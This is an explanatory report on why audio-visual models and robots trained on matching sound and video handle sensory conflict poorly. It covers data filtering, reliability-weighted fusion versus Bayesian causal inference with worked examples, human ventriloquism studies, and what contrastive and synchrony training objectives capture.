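# Why robots trained on matching sights and sounds can fail when the two disagree

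## Sensory conflict and how audio-visual models are trained

An audio-visual model is a neural network that takes in sound together with images or video. These models are used to recognise events, search video collections, identify which thing in a picture is making a noise and, more recently, guide robots. Most learn from ordinary recordings, where the sound and the picture usually come from the same event. In *Assessing the Contribution of Semantic Congruency to Multisensory Integration and Conflict Resolution*, Fu, Barros and colleagues (2018) define sensory conflict as a situation in which the visual and auditory channels "convey discordant information".

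A robot in a street might hear a bark from behind a parked car while its camera shows a silent dog a few metres to the left. *Seeing Sound, Hearing Sight* (Jia, Xie et al., 2025) opens with much the same scene. The robot's microphones and camera are working properly. What the robot should do depends on its job.

If the robot's job is to turn toward the sound, it should turn to the car, though the visible dog could mislead it. If its job is to name what it hears, the answer is "a dog barking", and the visible dog does no harm. It may even help, though a cat in the same spot would not. If its job is to report whether sight and sound match, it should report that they do not, because one dog is barking and a different dog is visible. To detect this, the robot has to compare where the sound comes from with where the visible dog is. If it compares only categories, it will find a dog in both the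 sound and the picture and wrongly report a match.

So no single way of treating the picture works for all three jobs. Ignoring it is right for turning and harmless for naming, but makes it impossible to report a mismatch. A model can fail even when that report is only a yes or no. Sudheer, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs* that VideoLLaMA 2, a language model that accepts video and sound, stayed near chance when judging whether synchronised but incompatible sound and video matched.

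### Encoders, embeddings and pairs

An encoder is the part of a network that turns raw input into a compact description. *Look, Listen and Learn* (Arandjelović and Zisserman, 2017) uses two. The vision encoder takes a single video frame of 224 by 224 pixels. The audio encoder takes one second of sound, converted into a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each pitch and moment. Each encoder outputs a list of 512 numbers called an embedding. The rest of the network receives only these embeddings.

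Models can combine sight and sound in different ways. Arandjelović and Zisserman join the two lists end to end and pass the resulting 1,024 numbers through a small fusion network, which classifies the frame and the sound as corresponding or not. *Pushing the Frontier of Audiovisual Perception with Large-Scale Multimodal Correspondence Learning* (Vyas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Perception Encoder Audiovisual, which places sounds, videos and captions in one shared space. Simply multiplying two embeddings then gives a score for how well they go together.

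A robot needs one more stage to produce movement. Roboticists call the whole mapping from observations to actions a policy. The policy in *Hierarchical Audio-Visual-Proprioceptive Fusion for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (2026) has separate encoders for sound, for a three-dimensional scan of the scene and for the state of the robot's own body. A fusion network merges their outputs into one embedding. A control network then turns that embedding into a movement, so it cannot recover any information the embedding leaves out.

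A matched training pair consists of audio and visuals from the same moment of the same video. The definition of a congruent pair is stricter, because the sound and the image or video must come from the same event and agree in place, time and meaning. Most matched pairs are congruent, but a fair number are not.

### Why video is attractive, and what the filters remove

Video appeals to developers because its sights and sounds are already paired, so nobody has to watch a clip and label it "dog". *Look, Listen and Learn* argues that a network can learn what violins and dogs look and sound like without labels if it is often shown violins with violin music and dogs with barking, but hardly ever a violin with a bark. Arandjelović and Zisserman trained their network on 400,000 ten-second clips from the photo site Flickr, and it processed 60 million pairs of frames and sounds in two days. The first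 training stage of Meta's encoder used 92 million audio and video samples, though its developers added machine-written captions.

Ordinary video also contains sound that has little to do with the picture. The person holding the camera talks, a narrator explains, or an editor lays music over a clip of someone shovelling snow. Morgado, Misra and Vasconcelos (2021), in *Robust Audio-Visual Instance Discrimination*, call such pairs faulty positives because they count as matches in training. The training data therefore does contain disagreement, but it is labelled as agreement. Learning from a faulty positive pushes a model towards treating an unrelated sound and picture as one event, which is close to the opposite of what the robot in the street needs.

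Developers therefore try to remove these clips or, as Morgado and colleagues do, give them less weight. For *ACAV100M* (2021), Lee, Chung and colleagues began with 140 million YouTube videos. They had already excluded gaming, animation, screencasts and music videos, mostly because the sound tends not to fit the picture or the scenes are artificial. They split the remaining videos into about 300 million clips and kept 100 million, chosen so that sound and picture would reveal as much as possible about each other. *Auto-ACD* (2023) describes a similar clean-up of AudioSet, a large collection of YouTube clips. Its filters removed 0.4 million videos, including explanatory videos with background music. Recent work in a related area also filters clips. *Foley-Omni* (2026), a system for generating soundtracks rather than for robot perception, learned only from clips that met minimum scores for audio-visual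 match and synchrony.

This filtering makes sense because a wrong label is worse than no example, but it also means that developers partly create the agreement between sight and sound in a modern training set. Among other things, they try to remove sounds that come from outside the frame, which a robot will hear every day.

### Conflicts of place, time and meaning

In *Continual Lifelong Learning with Neural Networks*, Parisi, Kemker and colleagues (2018) list three cues that are relevant to combining the senses: nearness in space, coincidence in time, and agreement in meaning. Sight and sound can disagree on any of the three. Location and timing are properties of the signals themselves, available before any learning about objects, while agreement in meaning depends on learned associations.

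A conflict of place arises easily when the object making the sound is out of view. Suppose a household robot has to fetch a ringing phone that is under a cushion on the right, while a silent phone of the same model lies on a table to the left. Both the sound and the picture indicate a phone, but in different places. The dog behind the car is another conflict of this kind.

A delayed audio stream creates a conflict in timing. If a wireless microphone adds half a second of delay, the robot sees a cup touch the table but hears the clink when the hand is already reaching for something else. Similar delays occur in laboratories. Parisi, Barros and colleagues (2018), in *A Neurorobotic Experiment for Crossmodal Conflict Resolution in Complex Environments*, put people and a humanoid robot in front of a large projection screen with loudspeakers behind it, and the set-up delayed both the pictures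 and the sounds. They had to align the two using a camera that took 1,000 frames a second, after which the average offset was zero, give or take 32 milliseconds.

Sight and sound can conflict in meaning even when they coincide in place and time. For example, a television in a living room might show a city skyline while a baby cries on the soundtrack. The cry comes from exactly where the robot is looking, but there is no baby. *What can computational models learn from human selective attention?* (2019) gives a simpler, textbook example, in which a picture of a dog is congruent with a bark and incongruent with a meow.

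The three kinds of conflict can occur together or separately, and experimenters can vary them independently. Fu and colleagues showed people four animated figures. One figure moved its lips while a voice came from its own position or from another figure's. The voice and the figure's appearance could each be male or female, so the researchers could compare a conflict of place with a mild conflict of meaning in the same scene.

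Each kind of conflict also takes different information to detect. Place requires some cue to direction, which usually means two or more microphones. Time requires a stretch of video, since a still frame has no onset to compare with the sound. Meaning requires knowledge of what things sound like. The network in *Look, Listen and Learn* receives one frame and one spectrogram, so it can use little except meaning, and its training requires only that something in the image correlate with something in the sound. The dog in the street and the bark behind the car therefore count as a match, which is correct for the training task but no use to a robot that has to turn the right way.

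### Conflict is different from a missing or noisy sense

A sense is missing when its channel delivers nothing, as when someone covers the camera or unplugs the microphone. It is noisy when its signal is degraded, as with a dark room, a grainy picture or loud music over a voice. In this report, a discordant pair is a sound and an image or video that are each clear but conflict in place, time or meaning.

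A conflict between the senses is easily confused with a missing or noisy sense, but the two call for different responses. When one sense is missing or noisy, a robot can rely on the other, and it can usually detect the problem from the bad channel alone because the image is black or the sound is mostly hiss. In a conflict, each channel seems fine on its own, and the robot can detect the problem only by comparing them. Trusting the clearer signal is a poor rule in that case, because a clear picture can still show the wrong dog.

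Researchers do not always distinguish sensory conflict from noise. In their robot experiment, Parisi, Barros and colleagues write that conflicts result from uncertain and unreliable senses, and give the example of someone trying to pick out a speaker in a room where music is playing. Seeing the speaker's lips move helps the listener, just as hearing helps when the light is bad. By Fu and colleagues' definition, this is noise, because nothing the listener sees contradicts what they hear.

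Jia and colleagues separate the cases more carefully in their test of sound localisation. In one condition, a bark comes from the position of a cat while a silent dog sits elsewhere in the image. In another, the image is blank grey or random noise, and only the sound carries information. In a third, the audio is silence or noise. Another condition, called "absent visual cue", has a bark coming from the position of, say, a cat, with no dog in the image. This is a conflict of meaning, not a loss of vision, because the image clearly shows a cat where the bark comes from. The same is true for any robot whose camera works but whose target is hidden behind another object.

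A robot that passes a test with its camera covered has not been shown to cope when the camera is pointed at a different dog from the one it hears.

### The claim to be tested

In 2018 Fu and colleagues wrote that most methods for learning from sight and sound together used congruent, co-occurring pairs and did not account for conflict. Parisi, Barros and colleagues similarly complained that year that researchers typically assume a complete and coherent stream of data. These criticisms suggest that a model trained mostly on matching sights and sounds has no learned rule for handling conflicts between them.

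The claim needs a qualification, because some of these models are also trained on mismatched pairs. The network in *Look, Listen and Learn*, one of the examples Fu and colleagues cite, is trained throughout on pairs that combine a frame from one video with a second of sound from another. Meta's encoder is trained on even more mismatches. Its training raises each sound's score with its own video and lowers that sound's score with every other video in the batch, so a batch of 100 clips yields 100 matched pairings and 9,900 mismatched ones. *Cooperative Learning of Audio and Video Models from Self-Supervised Synchronization* (2018) focuses on timing and trains its network to tell whether sound and video are in sync.

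In this kind of training, models learn only to give mismatched pairs a low score. The training target doesn't indicate which way to turn, which sense to rely on for which task, or what to report. Most of the mismatches are also crude, such as a violin paired with a bark, and are easy to reject. But a network that compares meanings would score a quiet dog paired with another dog's bark as a good match.

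None of this proves the claim. A low score might warn of a conflict if a later part of the system used it, and a model might learn a workable way to handle conflicts even though nobody meant to teach it one. A model can also fail on a conflict for simpler reasons, such as having only one microphone. Direct evidence for or against the claim comes from tests with discordant pairs, where both signals are clear and the right answer depends on the task.

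A robot must also take sound as input before a conflict between sight and sound can affect it. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Listen Before Act* that standard vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, take no sound from the surroundings. They tested their own robot, which does have audio input, by swapping the sound while keeping the images, the instruction and the robot's position fixed. A change in the predicted movement shows that the sound has some influence, but it is harder to establish whether it has the right influence when the images suggest a different movement.

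## How an observer can decide whether sight and sound share a source

To judge whether a sound has the right influence on a robot, we need to know how much influence it should have. Psychologists who study human perception have worked this out for a simple case, in which an observer (a person or a machine) sees one thing, hears one thing and has to say where the sound came from.

### Weighting each sense by its reliability

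No sense measures direction perfectly. If an observer measures the direction of the same sound many times, the results scatter around the true value, and their standard deviation (σ) measures the spread. Suppose σ is 2° for a robot's camera and 8° for its microphones. If the robot knows that the sight and the sound come from the same object, it should combine the two measurements and give the camera's more weight.

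Ghosh and Butler (2026), in *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration*, set out the usual rule, which weights each measurement by the inverse of its variance (σ²). With $x_V$ for the measured direction of the sight and $x_A$ for that of the sound, the combined estimate is

$$\hat{S} = w_V x_V + w_A x_A, \qquad w_V = \frac{1/\sigma_V^2}{1/\sigma_V^2 + 1/\sigma_A^2}, \qquad w_A = 1 - w_V$$

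For this robot, the camera gets 16/17 of the weight and the microphones get 1/17. The combined estimate has a variance of $\sigma_V^2\sigma_A^2/(\sigma_V^2+\sigma_A^2)$, which is lower than either sense's variance alone. Here the standard deviation falls only from 2° to 1.94°, because the microphones add so little. The gain is largest when both senses are equally precise.

People come close to following this rule. In *The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration*, Alais and Burr (2004) first measured how precisely each person could locate a brief blob of light or a brief click alone. The standard deviation was about 6° for the click, about 1° for the smallest blob and about 20° for the largest, most blurred one. They then presented a blob and a click together, up to 10° apart, and asked people to compare the pair's position with that of a pair in which the two coincided.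 People placed the event near the light when the blob was small, near the click when it was very large, and about halfway between when it was medium-sized. The rule predicted these results from the single-sense measurements, without any parameters fitted to the combined trials.

The rule works well when one sense is noisy. As the picture gets blurrier, the rule gives more weight to the sound. But it cannot handle a conflict between the senses, because the distance between the two measurements does not affect the weights or the variance. If the robot sees a dog at 0° and hears a bark at 30°, the rule places the bark a little under 2° from the dog, with a standard deviation of 1.94°, the same as if the two were 1° apart.

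As Ghosh and Butler point out, the rule for combining sight and sound assumes that they share a source. Applying it to every pair is called forced fusion. Alais and Burr's experiment could not show whether people do this, because they asked observers to imagine each blob and click as a single event, like a ball hitting the screen.

### Allowing for two sources

Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, infer the number of sources instead of assuming it. Their model first describes how the measurements arise. With probability $p_{common}$ there is one source (C = 1), at a position drawn from a bell curve centred straight ahead with standard deviation $\sigma_P$. Otherwise there are two sources (C = 2), each with its own position drawn from the same curve. Each sense then measures its source's position with its own error.

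The observer knows only the two measurements and has to work backwards. It starts by asking how probable this pair of measurements would be under each hypothesis. If there is one source, the answer is

$$p(x_V, x_A \mid C{=}1) = \frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{D}} \exp\left[-\frac{(x_V - x_A)^2\sigma_P^2 + x_V^2\sigma_A^2 + x_A^2\sigma_V^2}{2D}\right]$$

where $D = \sigma_V^2\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_V^2\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_A^2\sigma_P^2$. The term $(x_V - x_A)^2$ is what reliability weighting lacks. It makes a common source less and less plausible as the measurements move apart. If there are two sources, the measurements are independent and their probabilities multiply:

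$$p(x_V, x_A \mid C{=}2) = \frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{(\sigma_V^2+\sigma_P^2)(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_P^2)}} \exp\left[-\frac{x_V^2}{2(\sigma_V^2+\sigma_P^2)} - \frac{x_A^2}{2(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_P^2)}\right]$$

Bayes' rule turns these two likelihoods and the prior into the probability of a common cause:

$$p(C{=}1 \mid x_V, x_A) = \frac{p(x_V, x_A \mid C{=}1)\,p_{common}}{p(x_V, x_A \mid C{=}1)\,p_{common} + p(x_V, x_A \mid C{=}2)\,(1-p_{common})}$$

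The observer also works out where the sound would be under each hypothesis. With one source, it combines both measurements with the expectation that things lie near the centre. With two, it ignores the picture:

$$\hat{S}_{C=1} = \frac{x_V/\sigma_V^2 + x_A/\sigma_A^2}{1/\sigma_V^2 + 1/\sigma_A^2 + 1/\sigma_P^2}, \qquad \hat{S}_{A,C=2} = \frac{x_A/\sigma_A^2}{1/\sigma_A^2 + 1/\sigma_P^2}$$

Its final answer is the average of these two positions, weighted by the probability of each hypothesis:

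$$\hat{S}_A = p(C{=}1 \mid x_V, x_A)\,\hat{S}_{C=1} + p(C{=}2 \mid x_V, x_A)\,\hat{S}_{A,C=2}$$

### A worked example

In this example, the same robot has visual noise of 2° and auditory noise of 8°. Its spatial prior has a standard deviation of 20°, and its prior probability that a sight and a sound share a source is 0.5. The camera measures an object at 0°. The table shows the calculation for three measured directions of the sound.

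| | Sound at 5° | Sound at 15° | Sound at 30° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood with one source (× 10⁻⁴) | 7.99 | 1.83 | 0.013 |
| Likelihood with two sources (× 10⁻⁴) | 3.58 | 2.88 | 1.39 |
| Probability of a common cause | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.009 |
| Position if there is one source (forced fusion) | 0.3° | 0.9° | 1.7° |
| Position if there are two sources | 4.3° | 12.9° | 25.9° |
| Final estimate | 1.5° | 8.2° | 25.6° |

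If there is one source, the two measurements should differ only because of error, typically by about 8°, whereas with two sources they would typically differ by about 30°. A gap of 5° favours a common cause, so the robot places the sound close to the object. A gap of 30° from one source would require an error more than three and a half times the usual size, so the robot gives the picture almost no weight. It places the sound at 25.6° instead of 30° mainly because its calculation assumes that things tend to lie near the centre. Forced fusion would have placed that sound at 1.7°, about 28° from the position measured by the microphones.

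The middle column shows a drawback of averaging. The robot calculates that the sound is probably near either 1° or 13°, but its averaged estimate is 8.2°, where there may be nothing. Averaging gives the smallest squared error over many trials, which suits a robot turning its head. A robot that has to pick up one of two phones would do better to choose the more likely one, or to turn its head and listen again. A robot that has to report whether sight and sound match needs the probability of a common cause, which forced fusion doesn't calculate.

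### Ventriloquism in people

A ventriloquist moves a puppet's mouth in time with his own speech, and the audience hears the voice come from the puppet. In the laboratory, researchers replace the puppet with a flash and the voice with a short sound, then vary the distance between them.

Körding and colleagues recruited 20 students and analysed data from 19, excluding one who located sounds so poorly that the researchers called the person effectively deaf for the purposes of the study. Each flash and each burst of noise lasted 35 milliseconds and came from one of five positions, ranging from 10° left to 10° right. After each trial, the students pressed one key for where they had seen the flash and another for where they had heard the sound, so the two answers could differ, and they often did.

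The causal inference model has four adjustable numbers: the two noise levels, the width of the spatial prior and the prior probability of a common cause. It accounted for 97% of the variance in 250 data points, compared with 56% for forced fusion. Fitting the model to half of the data and testing it on the other half gave almost the same result, so the good fit was not just overfitting. The researchers also compared the models by log likelihood, on a scale where causal inference scores 0 and a lower score means a worse fit. Always fusing scored −311 and never fusing scored −25, so the students were much closer to keeping the senses apart than to fusing them every time.

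Other experiments also show that a light pulls the perceived location of a sound less strongly when the two are farther apart. Researchers usually express this pull as a percentage of the separation, so 100% means people hear the sound exactly where they see the light. *The role of conflict processing in multisensory perception* reports a fall from 65% at a separation of 6° to 20% at 24°. It also cites an earlier study in which the pull fell from 57% at 7° to 32.6% at 25°, and gives Körding and colleagues' own figures as 38% at 5° and 25% at 20°.

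The starting points differ a good deal, but the pull never reaches zero in any of the three. A pull of one quarter across a 20° gap is still a shift of 5°. Some of the remaining pull may come from a habit of answering near the middle, which the spatial prior is meant to capture. Either way, the pull changes gradually, as *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* stresses in its review of such experiments, and forced fusion cannot explain that change.

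In an earlier experiment that Körding and colleagues reanalysed, people pointed to a sound and also said whether it and a light had one cause or two. They pointed close to the light when they said one, but past the sound, on the side away from the light, when they said two.

The model reproduces this without any repulsion. Suppose the sound is straight ahead and the light is 5° to the right. On some trials, error shifts the heard position towards the light, and the listener decides there is one cause. On the remaining trials, error shifts it the other way, so the average heard position on those trials is to the left of the true position. The model explained 87% of the variance in these biases and 72% of the variance in judgements of whether there were one or two causes. The second figure matters more here because it suggests people have some access to the probability of a common cause as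 well as to the final position.

### When the conflict is in the meaning

In the McGurk effect, sight and sound coincide in place and time but indicate different syllables. *Multisensory correlation computations in the human brain* gives an example in which people see a face pronounce "ka", hear "pa", and perceive "ta". The listener has combined two clear signals into a syllable that matches neither, and a robot that did this could no longer report the mismatch.

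Meaning also affects where people hear a voice, though the evidence is mixed. *Assessing the Role of the ‘Unity Assumption’ on Multisensory Integration*, a review, describes an experiment with two faces on a screen, one with a mask over its mouth. Each face said "ka" or "pa" while a loudspeaker on one side played one of the same syllables, and people said which side the voice came from. Their answers shifted towards the visible mouth, especially when the lips and the voice produced the same syllable. Another study in the same review found that matching syllables made no difference.

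The formulas above use only direction, but an observer can also apply Bayes' rule to meaning. If place and meaning are independent for a given number of sources, the observer multiplies the evidence from each. Suppose the robot hears a bark 5° from a cat, and the measured directions are 2.2 times as likely with one source as with two. Suppose also, for illustration, that a bark and a cat are 20 times as likely to occur together with two sources as with one. Including meaning then lowers the probability of a common cause from 0.69 to 0.10, and the robot places the bark at 3.9° instead of 1.5°.

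In the example of the dog in the street, the robot sees a dog at 0° and hears a bark at 30°. The match in meaning between them wrongly favours a common cause. Even if it does so by 20 to 1, the probability of a common cause only rises from 0.009 to 0.16, and the robot should still place the bark at about 22° rather than at the dog.

### Judging a common cause from timing

When two dogs are close together, neither the location of a bark nor the fact that it is a bark shows which dog made it, but timing still can. If only one dog's jaw moves with each bark, that dog is the likelier source.

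Parise and Ernst (2016), in *Correlation detection as a general mechanism for multisensory integration*, propose a simple circuit for making that comparison. They adapted it from a model of how insects see motion, which compares the light reaching two neighbouring points of the eye. Their version compares a visual signal with an auditory one, in four steps:

1. A filter smooths each signal over time, so that a brief flash or click leaves a trace that fades over roughly a tenth of a second.
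2. The circuit makes two comparisons. In one it delays the visual trace with a second, slower filter and multiplies it by the auditory trace. In the other it delays the auditory trace instead.
3. It multiplies the two results together. The product is large only when both comparisons respond, which happens when flashes and clicks occur at nearly the same times. This is the measure of correlation.
4. It also subtracts one result from the other. The sign of the difference shows which sense came first.

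In a test of the circuit, five people, one of them Parise, watched and listened to random one-second sequences of five flashes and five clicks. The loudspeaker was directly behind the light, so both came from the same direction. The observers were to imagine the flashes and clicks as small explosions, and say whether the same explosions had caused both and which sequence came first. The computer generated the two sequences independently, so there was no correct answer, and the experiment measured only what makes people believe in a common cause.

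People tended to report a common source when the flashes and clicks lined up at short delays. The circuit's correlation output ranked the trials in almost the same order as people did. After grouping the trials into 30 bins, Parise and Ernst found a rank correlation of 0.96 for common-cause judgements and 0.99 for judgements of order. They had tuned the filters on the same experiment, so these figures alone could overstate how well the circuit matches people's judgements. But with the filters unchanged, the circuit also reproduced the pattern of results in several earlier studies of synchrony and timing.

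Unlike the Bayesian model, the circuit requires no list of hypotheses and no knowledge of what dogs sound like, only two signals that vary over time. Parise and Ernst also simulated a bank of such circuits, each tuned to a different direction. For a light and a sound that were simultaneous and slightly apart, the bank gave the reliability-weighted position, and the integration broke down as the delay between them grew. Cuppini, Di Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Audiovisual Perception Across Space and Time*, likewise use a simulated network to predict that a light should pull a sound's perceived position less as the interval between them grows, though this still needs to be tested in an experiment.

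Timing is not always informative. A refrigerator's steady hum, for example, has no onsets to match with anything visible. *Multisensory integration operates on correlated input from unimodal transient channels* (Parise and Ernst, 2025) reports later experiments in which people relied more on changes in the signals than on their steady level. If a dog stands still while a bark is heard, no visible change correlates with the bark, which is mild evidence that it came from somewhere else.

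### Where the calculation runs into trouble

The calculation keeps errors small on average, but even an observer who does it correctly will sometimes be fooled. In the worked example, a sound measured at 5° has a 31% chance of coming from a separate source, and whenever it does, the picture shifts the estimate in the wrong direction. Sights and sounds that arrive together from nearly the same place usually share a source, and a ventriloquist fools his audience by arranging an exception.

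The decision also depends on the observer knowing how noisy its senses are. People apparently underestimate the noise in their hearing, both when locating sounds and when timing them. *Humans use underestimates of auditory spatial and temporal uncertainty for perceptual inference* reached this conclusion by comparing models of people's answers across five tasks. If the robot took its auditory noise to be 4° when it was really 8°, the probability it assigned to a common cause for a sound at 15° would fall from 0.39 to 0.02, and it would separate many sights and sounds that belong together. A robot's developers can measure the noise in advance, but an echoing room will change it.

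Real scenes are also far more crowded than the example, which had one sight and one sound and therefore only two hypotheses. With five sounds and five visible objects, there are 1,546 ways to match them if each object makes at most one of the sounds and some can be left unmatched. With ten of each, there are more than 234 million. Good algorithms can skip most of the unlikely ones, but exact calculation soon becomes impractical. The example was also easier because bell curves have known formulas. Nobody has a formula for the probability of a particular image and spectrogram given that one dog produced both.

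Some researchers therefore use approximations, including neural networks that learn causal inference from examples. In *Closing the loop on multisensory interactions*, Tong, Parisi and colleagues (2018) designed a network of simulated neurons that approximates the average answers of Körding and colleagues' model. A crucial quantity, the initial probability of a common cause, still comes from outside the network.

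That prior has to come from outside the model. Körding and colleagues estimated it as 0.28 by fitting the model to the students' answers. In their experiment, the positions of the flash and the sound were chosen independently and matched on about one trial in five, which may be why the students were so ready to treat them as separate. The researchers add that outside the laboratory the value would vary with delay, context, visual experience and many other factors.

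The choice of prior makes a large difference. For a sound at 15°, raising the prior from 0.5 to 0.9 moves the estimate from 8.2° to 2.7°. For a sound at 30°, where the evidence for two sources is overwhelming, a prior of 0.99 still lowers the estimate from 25.6° to 14.4°. If a developer set the prior by measuring how often sight and sound belong together in a video collection, and filters had already removed most of the exceptions, the prior would be close to 1. At exactly 1, the calculation becomes forced fusion, and the robot would never separate the dog from the bark, however far apart they were.

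## What training on matched pairs teaches and leaves out

Developers rarely train an audio-visual network to estimate the probability that a sight and a sound have a common cause, because nobody has labelled millions of recordings with the number of sources in each. Instead, they use tasks whose answers can be derived from the video itself. The network judges whether a sound belongs with a picture, picks the right picture for a sound from a batch, or detects whether a soundtrack is in sync with the picture.

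### Judging whether a sound and an image correspond

Arandjelović and Zisserman trained their network to predict whether a video frame and one second of sound correspond. They made mismatched pairs by taking the frame and the sound from different random videos. The training rewards the network only for assigning a high probability to the right answer.

Half of the test pairs match, so guessing gives 50%. The network scored 78% on Flickr videos and 74% on a cleaner set of clips showing activities such as playing instruments and using tools. These scores are better than they look, because one frame and one second of audio often don't contain enough information to tell whether they match. In informal tests, people did only a few percentage points better.

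The task also taught the network a good deal about what things sound like, much as its designers hoped. A simple classifier built on the network's audio features identified 79.3% of recordings in a test with 50 kinds of everyday noise, compared with 81.3% for people.

Training on matched pairs teaches very little about where things are. The program mirrors the training pictures at random, so a dog on the left can end up on the right while the bark stays the same, and both versions count as a match. The last step of the vision encoder keeps only the strongest response to each visual feature, wherever in the image it occurred, so the embedding can register that there is a dog but holds little information about where it is.

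### Picking the right picture from a batch

Contrastive learning replaces the yes-or-no question with a multiple-choice one. Many audio-visual models use a loss called InfoNCE. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced it for predicting later parts of a signal from earlier ones.

For each sound in a batch of N clips, the program scores every picture by multiplying its embedding by the sound's, then converts the N scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the sound's own picture, averaged over the batch:

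$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s(a_i,v_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s(a_i,v_j)}}$$

Here $s(a_i, v_j)$ is the score of sound $i$ with picture $j$, and the other clips in the batch serve as the mismatches.

Van den Oord and colleagues worked out the score that a perfect network would learn. The right picture comes from the pictures that accompany this sound, with distribution $p(v|a)$, and the others come from pictures in general, with distribution $p(v)$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that picture $i$ is the right one is

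$$\frac{p(v_i|a)/p(v_i)}{\sum_{j} p(v_j|a)/p(v_j)}$$

The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal these, which requires

$$s^*(a,v) = \log\frac{p(v|a)}{p(v)} + c(a)$$

The first term measures how much more often a picture turns up with this sound than it does overall. The second term, $c(a)$, can take any value, because adding the same number to every picture's score for a given sound leaves the probabilities unchanged. A score of 2 can therefore mean different things for two different sounds, which makes it hard for a developer to choose a single cut-off below which a robot should raise an alarm. Many developers also train the network to choose the sound that goes with each picture. A network that minimized both losses perfectly would have the same constant for every sound in place of $c(a)$.

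*CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) interprets models in the style of CLIP, which matches images with text, the same way. But real networks only approximate the ideal. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) shows that InfoNCE does not reliably measure how much information two inputs share, and proposes a correction that recovers the ratio properly. The correction improved the estimates but not what networks learn from unlabelled data.

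### What a low score can and cannot reveal

In a hypothetical collection of clips, every picture shows a dog or a car, and every sound is a bark or an engine. Dogs with barks make up 45% of the clips, cars with engines 45%, dogs with engines 5%, and cars with barks 5%. Each kind of picture and each kind of sound occurs in half of the clips, so if sight and sound were unrelated, each combination would make up 25%. The scores below are natural logarithms, with $c(a)$ set to zero.

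| Pair | Probability | Probability if unrelated | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog with bark | 0.45 | 0.25 | 1.8 | 0.59 |
| Car with engine | 0.45 | 0.25 | 1.8 | 0.59 |
| Dog with engine | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| Car with bark | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.2 | −1.61 |

Given a bark and a choice between a dog and a car, the network uses these scores to assign the dog a probability of 1.8/(1.8 + 0.2), or 90%, which is correct for this collection. The score of −1.61 correctly indicates that a car and a bark occur together one-fifth as often as they would by chance.

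The score does not show why the pair is unusual. At least three different sequences of events would produce the same table, and a robot that has to find whatever is barking should respond differently to each.

| How the crossed clips arose | What lies behind a car with a bark | Where to look for the barker |
|---|---|---|
| In 20% of clips, something outside the frame, a dog or a car at random, makes the sound | Two sources | Away from the car |
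| In 10% of clips, a faulty recorder saves the wrong sound | A car, and a bark that isn't there | Nowhere |
| In 10% of clips, the object is a toy car that barks or a toy dog that hums like an engine | One source | At the car |

The network learns the same score, −1.61, in all three cases. That score is also a single number for the pair, so it doesn't show which sense to follow.

High scores have the same weakness. In the first history, half of the sounds from outside the frame happen to match the picture, so in one in nine of the clips with a dog and a bark, the bark comes from a different dog outside the frame. Those clips score 0.59 like the rest.

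### Detecting whether sound and video are in time

Owens and Efros (2018), in *Audio-Visual Scene Analysis with Self-Supervised Multisensory Features*, trained a network on mismatches that it could not detect from meaning alone. Each example is 4.2 seconds of video with sound. Half of the examples have aligned sound, and the other half have sound shifted by 2.0 to 5.8 seconds within the same video. If a dog barks throughout the video, the shifted sound still contains barking, so the network has to relate the movement of the jaw to the start of each bark. The network merges sound and picture early to make that comparison possible.

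After training on about 750,000 videos, the network was right 59.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The task was harder because many of the sounds came from outside the frame and had no visible movement to match. People scored 66.6% on a similar test in which they had 15 seconds of video and every shift between sound and picture was 5 seconds.

The choice of mismatches changed what the network learned. Owens and Efros trained the same network again on random pairings like those of Arandjelović and Zisserman, then adapted both versions to recognise human actions. The version trained on timing reached 82.1% accuracy and the version trained on random pairings reached 78.7%, probably because a network can reject most random pairings without analysing motion. Owens and Efros also found that their network's responses varied with movement on screen, whereas earlier single-frame networks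 mostly picked out objects that could make a sound.

Training on aligned clips and clips at least two seconds out of sync would help a robot facing two dogs, only one of which is moving its jaw. But the examples include no shorter delays, so the network isn't taught how to treat sound that a wireless microphone delays by half a second. The network also receives stereo sound, but the program flips the pictures left to right at random. Unless the program also swaps the two audio channels, a sound from the left will often accompany an object on the right, and the network will learn to ignore direction.

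### Shared information and information that only one sense carries

In all three tasks, a detail of the sound is useful only if it is related to something in the picture. A knock in a car's engine would matter to a mechanic, but it doesn't change how the car looks, so it doesn't help the network pick the right picture. *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations* (2026) proves this for contrastive learning, using a model in which each input combines a factor shared by both senses with a factor of its own. The ideal solution depends only on the shared factor, so the training doesn't reward an encoder for keeping the rest.

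Liang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Factorized Contrastive Learning*, measure the loss in relation to a task. They write $I(X;Y)$ for the information, in bits, that an input $X$ gives about the right answer $Y$. For two inputs it splits into three parts:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = S + U_1 + U_2$$

The first input, $X_1$, provides some information about the task target $Y$ that the second input, $X_2$, does not. This is $U_1 = I(X_1;Y|X_2)$, and $U_2$ is the same quantity with the inputs swapped. The information about $Y$ that the inputs share is $S = I(X_1;X_2) - I(X_1;X_2|Y)$. Liang and colleagues prove that ideal contrastive embeddings that keep only shared information lose both $U_1$ and $U_2$, however much the task depends on them.

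Real encoders don't fully match the proof's assumptions. Liang and colleagues built artificial pairs of inputs from known ingredients, some common to both inputs and some private to one, and measured how much of each the embeddings kept. Standard contrastive embeddings held about 12 bits of the common ingredients and about 4 bits of the private ones, even though nothing in the training required them to keep private information.

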